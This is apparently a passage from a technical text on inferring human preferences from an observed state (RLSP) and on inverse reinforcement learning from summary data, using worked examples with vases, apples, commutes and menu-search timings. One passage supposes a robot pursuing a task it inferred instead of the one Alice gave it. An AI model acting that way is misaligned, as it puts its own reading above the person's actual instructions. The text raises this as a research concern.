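With 100 states, four actions and twenty time steps, the forward pass goes through 8,000 combinations of state, action and time instead of more than a trillion action sequences, and the result is exact. However, the method has to list every state, and the number of states grows quickly as objects are added to the room. Ten vases that can each be intact or broken multiply the number of states by 1,024. Shah and colleagues therefore tested RLSP only in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans made of squares.

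They also put a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) on the weights, so the algorithm adds the gradient of the log prior to the gradient above. If the prior is centred on zero, this pulls every weight towards zero, and it pulls larger weights more strongly.

RLSP returns a single set of weights. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples from the whole posterior. It proposes a small random change to the weights, solves Alice's decision problem again, and computes the likelihood times the prior for the new weights. If this product rises, it always accepts the change. If the product falls to a third of its previous value, for example, it accepts the change with probability one third. Over many rounds, the accepted weights approximate the posterior. This version was slower and noisier in initial experiments, and they did not pursue it. They also reduced its samples to their mean, which loses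 the main advantage of sampling: the full set could show which weights remain uncertain, so that the robot could act cautiously or ask Alice.

### What an intact vase can establish

A simplified example, made up here for illustration and not taken from the RLSP experiments, shows how wide that uncertainty can be. Alice has had $T$ separate chances to save effort $c$ by breaking a vase that she values at $w$. If she treats each chance as a separate choice and $\beta=1$, she spares the vase each time with probability $1/(1+e^{c-w})$. It is still intact only if she has spared it every time:

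$$P(\text{intact})=\left(1+e^{\,c-w}\right)^{-T}$$

With $c=1$, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Chances | $w=0$ | $w=3$ | $w=5$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.000003 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

If the vase is intact after Alice has had ten chances to break it, that all but rules out that she is indifferent to it. The observed state is about 400,000 times as probable if $w$ is 5 as it is if $w$ is 0. But raising $w$ from 5 to 10 multiplies the probability by only 1.2, and any further increase adds less than 1%. The observed state therefore puts a lower bound on $w$ but barely limits how high it could be. If Alice had no chances to break the vase, the state gives no information about $w$.

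Because the probability keeps rising with $w$, the likelihood has no maximum, and without a prior the best estimate would be infinite. With ten chances and a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior peaks at about $w=2.2$ if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and at about 4.9 if it is 5, although the vase and Alice's behaviour are the same in both cases. A robot that has to weigh the vase against some benefit of its own would therefore be relying on a number that the analyst has largely chosen.

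The formula also applies to a vase far from Alice's route, where breaking it would take extra effort, so $c$ is negative. With $c=-5$ and a single chance to break it, the vase stays intact with probability 0.993 if she is indifferent and 0.99995 if she values it at 5. These probabilities are nearly equal, so the intact vase is almost no evidence that she cares about it. It is evidence against a strong wish to see it broken, since someone who valued breaking it at 10 would have left it intact with probability only 0.007.

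### Five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds to show what RLSP can and cannot do. In each, the robot receives a specified reward that leaves out something Alice cares about, and they score the robot's behaviour by her true reward. The robot knows where Alice started and sees the state she left. It then adds the reward it infers to the specified one and plans to maximize the sum.

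They compared RLSP with three simpler policies. The first follows only the specified reward. The second also penalises any difference between the current features and those of the observed state. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| World | Specified reward only | Penalty for differences | Relative reachability | RLSP |
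|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, train in the specified reward | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Distant vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

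In the room with a vase, the shortest way to the purple door goes through the vase. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot goes around the vase. RLSP also infers a small positive weight on carpets because Alice's likely routes to her own door happened to cross them, which is spurious but harmless here.

The toy train tests whether an algorithm can separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A train runs around a track and breaks if someone steps on it. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since Alice's preferences aren't needed to explain where the train is. The policy that penalises differences from the observed state breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

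In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no task. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that she likes apples in baskets and dislikes apples on trees, and the robot continues harvesting. Neither penalty could have produced this behavior, because a penalty can only discourage changes. The result therefore shows that RLSP can infer a task, but provides little evidence of how well it does so compared with other methods. Shah and colleagues are not sure that inferring tasks is desirable, since a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

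The battery world has a train that stops unless it gets a new battery within ten time steps, and nobody replaces used batteries. Alice started with two and has used one. RLSP infers that she wants the train to run. Even when the specified reward covers only the purple door, the robot takes the remaining battery to the train and otherwise waits at the door. Both penalties count a used battery as damage. This world is the best case for inferring preferences instead of limiting change, because the right action is irreversible and Alice wants it.

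Lindner and Shah later ran their scaled-up algorithm on the same five worlds with the same hand-written features, and it behaved like RLSP in all of them. They also tried a shortcut that rewards states with features like those of the observed state, without simulating the past. In the battery world, the shortcut inferred that the robot should save the battery, since the observed state contains one. The scaled-up algorithm avoids this error because it simulates how the other battery disappeared.

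These tests still gave RLSP a lot of help. The robot knew exactly how each world worked, and its features already included broken vases and apples in baskets. The experimenters also tuned the constant that balances the inferred reward against the specified one, for RLSP and its competitors. Lindner and Shah acknowledge there is no clear way to set this constant. In their rerun, they gave the inferred reward more and more influence until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had designed the specified reward to cause bad behaviour, but a robot in a real house would not know whether its instructions were bad.

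The two rewards also tend to conflict, since the inferred one usually favours the observed state and Alice gives the robot instructions because she wants something to change. If her room is messy, the inferred reward will not encourage the robot to tidy it, even if she has asked it to. Shah and colleagues also tried combining the rewards by centring the prior for Alice's weights on the specified reward, but the results were much the same, and simple addition seemed slightly more robust. They suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was working on and the things she wanted to keep as they were, so that the robot could adopt only the second part. A single state does not show which part is which, but observing several people might help, because they would have different tasks but mostly agree about not breaking vases.

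### Where Alice started

In the room with the distant vase, Alice started in the bottom left corner and had no reason to go near the vase. RLSP correctly infers almost nothing about the vase, but the robot breaks it.

The robot avoids the vase when it doesn't know where Alice started. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiments with a uniform prior over starting states, so Alice could have begun anywhere. She might have started at the purple door, from which the shortest route to her goal goes through the vase. An intact vase is therefore some evidence that she went around it, and RLSP infers a negative weight.

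The amount of evidence depends on how likely those starting points are. Using the vase formula with $c=1$, suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice started where she had one chance to save effort by breaking the vase, and a 90% chance that she had none. The vase is then intact with probability 0.93 if she is indifferent to it and 0.998 if she values it at 5, so finding it intact favours the higher value by a factor of only 1.08. Such slight evidence was enough to change the robot's route in the gridworld, because the constant that balances the two rewards can amplify a small weight.

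Uncertainty about where Alice started made the robot more cautious, but it did not make the inference more accurate. Alice did start in the corner, so the histories that led the robot to protect the vase never took place. The same reasoning would have protected a cardboard box in the same spot, even if Alice had been happy to see it flattened. Caution was right in this case because the experimenters had decided that Alice cared about the vase.

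In the other worlds, the uniform prior changed the weights but not the robot's success. The weight on broken vases became less negative, because from many starting points Alice had no chance to break one. The spurious weight on carpets shrank to almost nothing, since the possible routes no longer all crossed them. The weight on apples also fell, because the basket might already have held one or two apples when Alice began. In the battery world, RLSP inferred a very small positive weight on the train losing charge, but the robot still delivered the battery. Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior over starting states needs no special care. That fits the robot's behavior in these worlds, but the changes in the weights could matter in a task where the competing considerations are more closely balanced.

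### How long Alice has been acting

The observer also has to assume a horizon $T$, and the state may give little indication of how long Alice has been there. Shah and colleagues ran RLSP with horizons that were too short and too long, and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They used the uniform prior over starting states because a known start and a wrong horizon often contradict each other. If Alice needed ten steps to produce the observed state from the known start, no four-step history from that start leads to it.

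Horizons that were too short made the robot perform worse. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so the observer remains unsure which one she had. When the horizon was too long, RLSP still learned correctly what to avoid, but it did worse at learning what to do.

The vase table shows why the robot still learns to avoid breaking the vase when the observer overestimates how many chances there were to break it. If the observer assumes 100 chances when there were ten, $w = 3$ goes from plausible to nearly impossible, and the lowest plausible value of $w$ rises. The robot is then more careful with the vase than Alice would require, which does little harm unless protecting it interferes with something more important.

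Apples work the other way round. In a second made-up example, Alice has $T$ separate chances to pick an apple. Each apple is worth $w$ to her and costs effort $c$, so she picks one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{c-w})$ at each chance. The basket now holds two apples, which has the probability

$$P(\text{two apples})=\binom{T}{2}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{T-2}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the possible pasts, meaning the different pairs of chances at which she could have picked them. It does not depend on her preferences, so it does not affect the estimate. The probability is highest at $p=2/T$, which gives

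$$w-c=\ln\frac{2}{T-2}$$

For $T=5$ the estimate is −0.41, and for $T=100$ it is −3.89. If picking an apple takes one unit of effort, the estimated value of an apple is therefore 0.59 with the short horizon and −2.89 with the long one. It turns negative when the number of chances rises from seven to eight. From the same basket, an observer would infer that Alice likes apples or that she dislikes them, depending only on how long the observer thinks she has been near the tree. The usual approximate standard errors, about 0.9 for the short horizon and 0.7 for the long one, are too small for random error to explain the difference, so an observer who assumes the wrong horizon could be quite confident of the wrong answer.

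A long horizon causes a different problem in the battery world. If Alice has been acting for 100 time steps, the observed state is possible only if she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. Hardly any reward would make her do that, so the algorithm has no good explanation for the state.

### How much harm a wrong model does

Shah and colleagues report that RLSP degrades gracefully when the horizon is wrong. At worst, they found, the robot did about as well as it would have by following the specified reward alone. We would expect this if a wrong horizon only made the evidence uninformative, because the prior would then keep the weights near zero and the specified reward would determine the robot's behavior.

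The apple calculation shows that a bad horizon can do more than that. A weight of −2.89 is not close to zero, and a robot that added it to a request for apples could refuse to bring any. An experiment in the apple world could easily fail to reveal this error because the specified reward there is zero. A robot that doesn't care about apples and a robot that avoids them may both leave the trees unpicked and earn similar scores. To find out whether RLSP can make a robot worse, researchers would need tests in which the specified reward already leads to good behaviour that a wrong inference could spoil. The only such test in the five gridworlds is the version of the battery world whose specified reward includes the train.

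Shah has since become more pessimistic, and expects slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the set of actions to cause large errors in the inferred reward. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the experiment, in which the horizon was wrong but the dynamics, features and actions were exactly right. Such an error could arise if a low railing protected the vase and the observer's model left it out. The observer would then think Alice had ten chances to break the vase when she had none. It would conclude that she values the vase at 3 or more, even though the vase being intact is no evidence of her preferences.

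Later descriptions are less favourable, even for the horizon alone. Chandra and colleagues call RLSP "highly sensitive" to it, and Lindner and Shah write that a wrong value could cause bad results. Shah and colleagues themselves warn that the robustness they found may be specific to their gridworlds. This supports a narrow version of their claim, that in a small world the observer otherwise understands perfectly, overestimating the horizon mostly preserves what RLSP learns about which damage to avoid.

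### A plan in progress

Even with the correct horizon, RLSP can infer the wrong reward, because it assumes that Alice's plans end at the moment of observation. Suppose the robot arrives the day before she moves house and finds her living room full of packed boxes. She packed them in order to live somewhere else, but the model includes no reward after the observation, so it can explain the packing only if she likes having boxes in her living room. If the effort of packing reduces her reward by one unit, for example, the boxes must add three units for her to pack them with a probability of 88%. A robot that acted on this inferred reward might try to keep the boxes where they are.

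Assuming a longer horizon would not help, since it adds time only before the observation. The assumption that the person's plan ends at the observation makes more sense in ordinary IRL, where a demonstration usually ends when the person has finished the task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make long-term plans and that an observer who sees only part of one may infer bad rewards, but they did not test how serious the problem is.

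Chandra and colleagues removed both assumptions about time in 2023. Their algorithm accounts for past routes of every length and allows the observation to fall anywhere between a person's starting point and goal. They assume the snapshot is equally likely to be taken at any point along a route, so a route with $n$ states that passes through the observed one gives that state a probability of $1/n$. To avoid tracing routes back forever, the algorithm randomly stops or continues after each step, and it reweights the results so that stopping early introduces no bias.

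With this change, a move to a new home becomes a possible explanation for the boxes, but not necessarily the preferred one. Suppose the plan to own packed boxes passes through five states and the plan to move passes through ten. If Alice follows either plan reliably, the boxes have probability 1/5 under the first plan and 1/10 under the second, so they are twice as likely under the wrong explanation. The observer infers the move only with a prior belief that people rarely want packed boxes for their own sake.

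The algorithm also solves a narrower problem than RLSP. It assumes that the person has one goal state and infers which state that is. It cannot represent a wish to keep vases intact on the way to somewhere else, because that wish concerns every state along the route. The method can handle an unfinished plan, but it cannot infer preferences about side effects, which RLSP did best.

### What came after the gridworlds

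RLSP dates from 2019, and its experiments are tiny by current standards. Few researchers appear to have built on it directly. Besides the work of Chandra and colleagues, the main successor is the 2021 algorithm by Lindner and Shah, which uses learned models instead of the exact calculation and was tested on simulated robots. Other work uses the idea that a state contains evidence about preferences but doesn't simulate the past.

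*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the observed state as if people had picked it from all possible states. In its example, a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet shows no sign of wear, people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should probably do the same. The method scores a state by giving equal weight to every history that could have led to it, whatever Alice's preferences are. Treating the state as a choice puts it in the same mathematical form as other evidence about rewards, such as demonstrations and comparisons, so a robot can combine them.

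Treating the state as a direct choice is a simplification that weakens the evidence from an intact vase. If all weights are zero, every state is an equally good choice, so an intact vase is as likely as a broken one. In RLSP, an indifferent Alice who walked past the vase many times would probably have broken it, which is why the intact vase provides strong evidence in the vase table.

Household robotics has moved towards combining the state with other observations. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a robot that has to put new objects on the shelves and tables of a partly arranged room. The robot uses both the current positions of objects and earlier observations of the same user arranging things. The earlier observations help because many people would accept several places for the same object, and a single arrangement shows only one of them. This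 is a related problem, but it doesn't test RLSP because the robot has seen its user act.

### Preferences that nobody acted on

RLSP also cannot recover preferences that are satisfied without anyone acting on them. People want to breathe oxygen, but they didn't put it in the atmosphere. Alice's choices have almost no effect on the oxygen in the air, so its level is about equally probable whether she needs oxygen or not. An observer who saw people burning fuel and raising the level of carbon dioxide might even infer that they wanted more of it. Shah and colleagues consider this limitation minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable AI systems, which could affect things that no person has ever been able to change.

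People are suited to their atmosphere because they evolved in it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes this among three reasons why the world contains information about human preferences: people have improved the world in the past, they will go on improving it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the conditions on Earth. The paper uses this to define how bad an AI system's actions are. It compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the system with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer the system brings the world to that second value, the more it has undone what people built or already had, and the more catastrophic its performance. By this standard, losing the oxygen in the atmosphere would be a catastrophe, while a broken vase is only a loss.

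Their definition relies on the connection between the world and human preferences but gives no way to infer one from the other. To infer from the atmosphere that Alice wants oxygen, an observer would need a model of how environments shape the preferences of the creatures that evolve in them. That knowledge belongs in the prior $p(\theta)$, which would give a high probability to rewards that suit conditions on Earth. The observer would then conclude from biology that Alice wants breathable air, and simulating her past actions would add no evidence.

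## A commute known only by its duration

Alice can take several routes to work, each with different scenery. Can an observer who knows only how long her commute takes infer what scenery she likes? *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) uses this question to introduce a more general form of IRL. A summary function, $\sigma$, turns each history (a "path" in the paper) into an observation that usually contains less information. For the commute, $\sigma$ returns the duration. Inference from an observed state, covered in the earlier sections, is the special case where $\sigma$ returns the last state of the history.

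Evidence about people is often incomplete in this way. A company can log clicks much more cheaply than it can track eyes, and it may keep totals in its database but delete the details. A statistics office may publish only figures that don't identify anyone.

### Three ways to compute the likelihood

For $N$ commutes, the likelihood of the weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{\xi}P(\xi_{i\sigma}\mid\xi)\,P(\xi\mid\theta)$$

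Here $\xi$ is a path and $\xi_{i\sigma}$ is the summary of the $i$-th commute. The first factor is the probability that $\xi$ would produce that summary. If the clock is exact, this probability is one for paths of the recorded duration and zero for all others. The second factor, from the first section, is the probability that Alice takes the path if her weights are $\theta$.

The exact method goes through every path, which is practical only when the paths are short.

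The Monte Carlo method simulates a sample of paths for each candidate $\theta$ and averages the first factor over them. If 120 of 1,000 simulated commutes take 14 minutes, the estimated likelihood of a 14-minute commute is 0.12. If none does, the estimate is zero, and a single observed 14-minute commute would rule out those weights. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore add a small constant, one divided by the number of simulated paths.

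Their ABC method takes the likelihood to be the probability that simulated summaries come close enough to the observed ones, the same test used for the thrown ball. The observer only has to run the summary function, so the method works even when nobody can write down the probability of a summary given a path.

All three methods must recompute the traveller's best policy for every candidate $\theta$. To save time, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski try a few hundred candidates and fit a smooth surface to the results. They also use this surface to choose which candidates to try next.

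### Two dislikes with the same detour

A small map, made up here for illustration, shows what a duration can leave open. Alice has three routes to work:

| Route | Minutes | Crosses the marsh | Crosses the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | yes | yes |
| Northern | 14 | no | yes |
| Southern | 14 | yes | no |

The four extra minutes lower her reward by two units, crossing the marsh lowers it by $m$, and crossing the wood lowers it by $w$. She is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$. If she dislikes the marsh ($m=4$, $w=0$), she takes the northern route on 87% of days and the southern one on about 2%, so 88% of her commutes last 14 minutes. If she dislikes the wood instead ($m=0$, $w=4$), the two percentages swap and 88% of her commutes still last 14 minutes.

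The Boltzmann formula gives the odds of a long commute for any pair of dislikes:

$$\frac{P(14\text{ minutes})}{P(10\text{ minutes})}=e^{-2}\left(e^{m}+e^{w}\right)$$

An observer who timed Alice's commute for years would learn only $e^m+e^w$ about her preferences. The same durations are consistent with her disliking both kinds of terrain by about 3.3 units each.

As with the thrown ball, averaging two good answers can produce a bad one. The first two possibilities average to a dislike of two units for each terrain, but with those preferences Alice would have a long commute on only 67% of days.

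Commutes from another starting point can break the tie. Suppose Alice sometimes leaves from her sister's house, where the direct road crosses only the marsh and a detour again lowers her reward by two units. She takes the detour 88% of the time if she dislikes the marsh and 12% of the time if she does not mind it. Observing one long trip from there multiplies the odds that she dislikes the marsh by 7.4. A precise clock would also help if the northern route took a minute longer than the southern one.

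### What the grid experiments recovered

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested their methods on a grid version of the commute. A simulated traveller starts at a random cell on the edge and walks to a goal in the centre. Walls of two or three kinds of terrain run across the grid at random, and each kind has its own penalty. The observer knows the map, the starting cell and the number of steps, but not the route. Because the starting cell varies, the traveller faces different choices of terrain on different trips. The same kind of variation helped in the example with the sister's house.

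Across 30 repetitions on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells, all three methods recovered the penalties much better than a random guess, with no statistically significant difference between them. Excluding paths of more than twelve steps kept the exact method feasible, but removed 3% of the observations on the 9 by 9 grids and 7% on the 11 by 11 grids. The two approximate methods also recovered the penalties on larger grids, where the exact method would have taken too long.

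So duration can be enough to infer preferences, at least under these favourable conditions. The same simulator was used to produce the data and to infer the penalties, and the true penalties were evenly spaced, partly to make them easier to identify. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also measured how well the inferred penalties predicted new trips, but they scored only the predicted number of steps, so the test would not have detected an inference that confused two equally long routes.

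They plotted the full likelihood for a few of the grids. In the one they present as representative, which has two kinds of terrain, the data determined the ratio of the penalties well but not their scale. In another example the data determined both penalties, and in a third, neither.

The uncertainty about scale probably doesn't come from a trade-off between reward size and randomness, because the simulated traveller plans optimally and the observer knows that each step costs 0.05, which in principle fixes the scale. But the true penalties were 0.33 and 0.67 per cell, and a two-step detour costs only 0.1, so the traveller would make that detour to avoid one cell of either terrain even if both penalties were halved. The durations reveal the scale only when avoiding the terrain takes a long detour that is barely worth making. The ratio of the penalties matters more often, because it determines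 which terrain the traveller crosses when there is no way around both.

### Timing people who search a menu

The same researchers also applied ABC to data from real people. The data came from another group's study, in which 21 participants searched for a given item in an eight-item drop-down menu and clicked it as quickly as they could. Sometimes the item was missing and they had to say so. The model assumes that users search the menu in the way that best balances speed against the risk of a wrong answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm finds this strategy, with a penalty for every millisecond spent.

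Kangasrääsiö and Kaski inferred three quantities from the completion times: how long the eyes rest on an item (the fixation time), the extra delay for selecting it, and the probability that the user recalls the whole menu after the first glance. The first two also set penalties in the reward function, since the user tries to save time. The most probable values were 260 milliseconds, 50 milliseconds and 80%.

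In the posterior, fixation time was correlated with both selection delay and recall, because a shorter selection delay or better recall can make up for the time added by longer fixations. Recall and selection delay were not significantly correlated, probably in part because selection takes time only when the item is present, so the times for missing items help to separate the two.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski conclude that the three parameters can be identified and that the posterior describes the remaining uncertainty well. The eye movements, which they did not use for the fit, give reason to doubt this. The table compares their results with those of an earlier paper, *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016), which fitted a slightly different version of the model to data from the same experiment.

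| | Users | 2016 fit | 2017 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, item present | 970 ms | 980 ms | 980 ms |
| Completion time, item missing | 470–490 ms | 570 ms | 430 ms |
| Eye movements, item present | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Eye movements, item missing | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Inferred fixation time | | 290 ms | 260 ms |
| Inferred selection delay | | 300 ms | 50 ms |
| Inferred recall probability | | 87% | 80% |

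(The 2016 paper counts fixations and the 2017 paper counts the jumps between them, and their averages for the users are the same.)

Both fits predict 980 milliseconds when the item is present, within 10 milliseconds of the true average. In the 2016 fit, users look at about two items and then take 300 milliseconds to select one, while in the 2017 fit they look at about three and select almost at once. Looking and selecting together take about 910 milliseconds in the 2016 fit and 860 in the 2017 fit, and the time the eyes spend moving would cover most of the rest. Completion time alone doesn't favour either fit, but the eye movements clearly favour the 2016 one. This evidence is imperfect because eye tracking is often inaccurate on small menus. The 2016 model also had an advantage, because its designers had looked at users' eye movements when deciding what to add to it.

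Kangasrääsiö and colleagues first fitted only the fixation time, using an even coarser summary that pooled the trials with and without the item. The model predicted an average of 0.93 seconds, close to the true average of 0.92, but pooling had hidden a larger error. The predicted times for trials without the item were several times too long. When they refitted the same model to match both averages, the inferred fixation time fell from 244 to 210 milliseconds. If a model is correct, the choice of summary should mainly affect how certain the estimate is. Because this model was wrong, the choice also changed the estimate itself.

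### What a summary has to keep

A summary is sufficient if it leads to the same posterior as the full data, for any data and any prior. For a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads in twenty tosses is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. Hoffmann and Onnela (2022), in *Minimising the Expected Posterior Entropy Yields Optimal Summary Statistics*, point out that sufficient summaries of a fixed size exist only for exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. For most simulators, an analyst can at best find the summary that loses the least information among those considered.

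Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, give an exact expression for the loss. Let $Y$ be the full data, $S$ the summary, and $\Pi_Y$ and $\Pi_S$ the posteriors based on each. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_Y\,\|\,\Pi_S)=I(\theta;Y)-I(\theta;S)$$

The left-hand side is the average distance between the two posteriors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if they are identical. On the right, $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about $\theta$ on average. The posterior from a summary is the average of the full-data posteriors for all data sets with that summary, weighted by how probable each data set is.

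Suppose Alice dislikes either the marsh or the wood by four units, with equal prior probability. An observer who saw her take the northern route would be 98% sure that she dislikes the marsh, and one who saw her take the southern route would be 98% sure that she dislikes the wood. The two routes are equally probable overall, so an observer who knows only that the commute took 14 minutes would average these posteriors and remain at 50%. The duration therefore provides no information about which one she dislikes, whereas seeing the route would provide an average of 0.77 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question.

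A summary that leaves out relevant detail makes the posterior wider on average, and it can replace two confident answers with a single uncertain one. If the simulator is right, the posterior is still correct given the summary, so an observer who reports 50% after timing Alice has reasoned correctly.

The words "on average" matter when someone chooses a summary. One proposed method picks whichever summary gives the narrowest posterior for the data at hand. Hoffmann and Onnela show how this can fail, using four measurements from a bell curve of unknown width. In about 30% of simulated data sets, the posterior from a sufficient summary was wider than the prior, usually because the data were surprising. An analyst who followed the method would then discard the evidence when it should change their mind the most.

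Adding more summaries can also make the inference worse. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) gives an example in which the sample mean is already sufficient, and adding the standard deviation strongly biases the result because the observed mean and standard deviation are inconsistent with the model.

### The wrong model from the right summary

Observers sometimes also have to choose between models, such as two accounts of how Alice makes decisions. A summary that is sufficient for the parameters of each model can still be useless for choosing between them. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (Robert, Cornuet and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this with two distributions for counts, an example that can be restated in terms of apples.

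Alice's basket was empty five days ago and now holds ten apples. Under the first model, she picks apples at random moments but at a constant average rate, so the number per day has a Poisson distribution. Under the second, she stops for the day with some fixed probability before each apple, so the number per day has a geometric distribution. The total is a sufficient statistic for the rate in the first model and the stopping probability in the second.

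Analysts compare models with the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, each averaged over the prior. Robert and colleagues show that the Bayes factor for the full data $y$ and the one for a summary $\eta$ that is sufficient within both models are related by

$$B_{12}(y)=\frac{g_1(y)}{g_2(y)}\;B_{12}^{\eta}(y)$$

Here $g_i(y)$ is the probability of the detailed data under model $i$ given the summary. With the priors that Robert and colleagues use, the total alone favours the Poisson model by a factor of 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. If Alice picked two apples every day, the daily record would favour the Poisson model by a factor of 15. If she picked all ten on one day, the basket would look the same, but the daily record would favour the geometric model by a factor of about 7,500. More computing would not help an observer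 who kept only the total, and neither would watching for longer, because the Bayes factor based on the total settles at a finite value as the number of days grows.

Robert and colleagues also measured how often this matters in population genetics, where ABC originated. They simulated 100 data sets in which three populations had separated in one of two possible orders, and compared ABC's choices with those based on a close approximation to the full likelihood. The two methods almost always agreed when ABC used 24 summary statistics, but reached opposite conclusions for 12% of the data sets when it used 15. In a second, more complicated experiment, they disagreed for 26%. The data sets were deliberately small to make the choice difficult, and in an experiment with much more genetic data, ABC always chose the correct model. The problem is therefore most serious when evidence is scarce, as it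 is with a single observed state.

In *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011) worked out when a summary can identify the right model, given enough data. Under some technical conditions, this depends on the summary's average value. If only the true model can reproduce that average, the Bayes factor eventually favours it. If both models can, the Bayes factor eventually favours the one with fewer effective parameters, whichever is true, and if they have equally many, it never decisively favours either.

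Marin and colleagues compare a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have an unknown centre and a variance of one. ABC could not tell them apart using the mean, median and variance, even with 1,000 observations, because both models can reproduce all three. It could tell them apart using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle value, which is about 0.67 for the normal distribution and 0.49 for the Laplace. This statistic contains no information about the centre, so an analyst choosing summaries to estimate the centre would have left it out. They suggest simulating from both models beforehand to check whether the summaries' averages differ.

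### From hand-picked to learned summaries

Analysts used to choose their summaries largely by judgement. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, proposed a systematic alternative. They proved that using each parameter's posterior mean as a summary minimises the squared error of the estimates.

Regression can approximate the posterior means, which are not known in advance. The analyst draws many parameter values, simulates a data set for each, and fits a formula that predicts the parameter from the data. The formula may use a hundred or more quantities computed from the data, such as squares and cubes of the measurements. A preliminary run of ABC can first narrow the range of parameter values to simulate. The analyst then runs ABC with the formula's predictions as the summaries, because the regression gives only a point estimate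 and ABC adds a measure of uncertainty. In tests on several models, including queues, chemical reactions and the spread of tuberculosis, the method often gave substantially more accurate results than summaries from earlier papers.

The posterior mean is a bad summary when different possible values cancel out in the average. Suppose the observer wants to know the difference between Alice's two dislikes, $m-w$, and starts with a prior that treats marsh and wood alike. On the map with three routes, the posterior mean of the difference is zero whatever the durations are. The regression would always predict zero, so ABC would return the prior. But the durations do contain some information, because frequent long commutes mean that she strongly dislikes at least one of marsh and wood. Hoffmann and Onnela demonstrate the same failure with a parameter whose sign does not affect the data.

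They recommend choosing the summary that leaves the least uncertainty on average over simulated data sets, which is equivalent to minimising the loss in Bansal and colleagues' formula. They train a two-part neural network, in which the first part compresses the data into a few numbers and the second turns those numbers into a posterior. The training objective is the same as in NPE, so the network learns the summary and the posterior together, and it can represent a posterior with two peaks.

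A learned summary still depends on the prior. In one of Hoffmann and Onnela's examples, a negative parameter changes the spread of the data and a positive one changes their average. If the prior favours positive values, the sample mean is informative and the sample variance contains practically no information, while a prior that favours negative values reverses this. An observer who trained a network on the assumption that Alice probably likes apples could therefore learn a summary that works badly if she doesn't.

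A network trained this way has to handle all possible data sets, so it may be inaccurate for the one observed. Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, therefore add a second stage for the observed data. They either keep the learned summary and run ABC from several starting points drawn from the network's posterior, or retrain the summary on simulations that resemble the observation. They also prove, for two classes of model, that the number of simulations needed grows only polynomially with the number of observations; without a compact summary, it could grow far faster.

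Bansal and colleagues study how precise a summary has to be. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, so even a single-number summary has to be more precise. For each parameter, a hundredfold increase in observations requires at least about 3.3 more bits. They also prove that, for a limited amount of information, adding the right kind of random noise to a summary can preserve the posterior better than any fixed rule, provided no observation rules out any parameter value. In tests on four simulators, the ranking of network designs changed with the amount of information allowed. A design may therefore appear better only because it passes on more information.

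None of these methods can recover information that is missing from the data. If the data consist only of durations from Alice's home, every learned summary is a function of those durations and cannot distinguish the marsh from the wood. In the menu study, a learned summary of the completion times would have the same limitation, and adding the eye movements to the data would remedy it.

### Features as summaries

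The features in a reward function also act as a summary. Suppose that an observer has a complete film of Alice, in a world without chance, and that her reward is linear in the features. With a known starting state, horizon and $\beta=1$, the kind of noisy choice described in the section on different rewards gives each history $\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^{\top}F(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

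where $F(\tau)$ is the total of each feature over the history and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weights interact with the film only through $F(\tau)$, so the feature totals are sufficient. The observer could write down a few numbers, delete the film, and lose nothing that bears on the weights. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski accordingly count averages of such totals, which several older IRL methods take as their input, among the summaries of a path.

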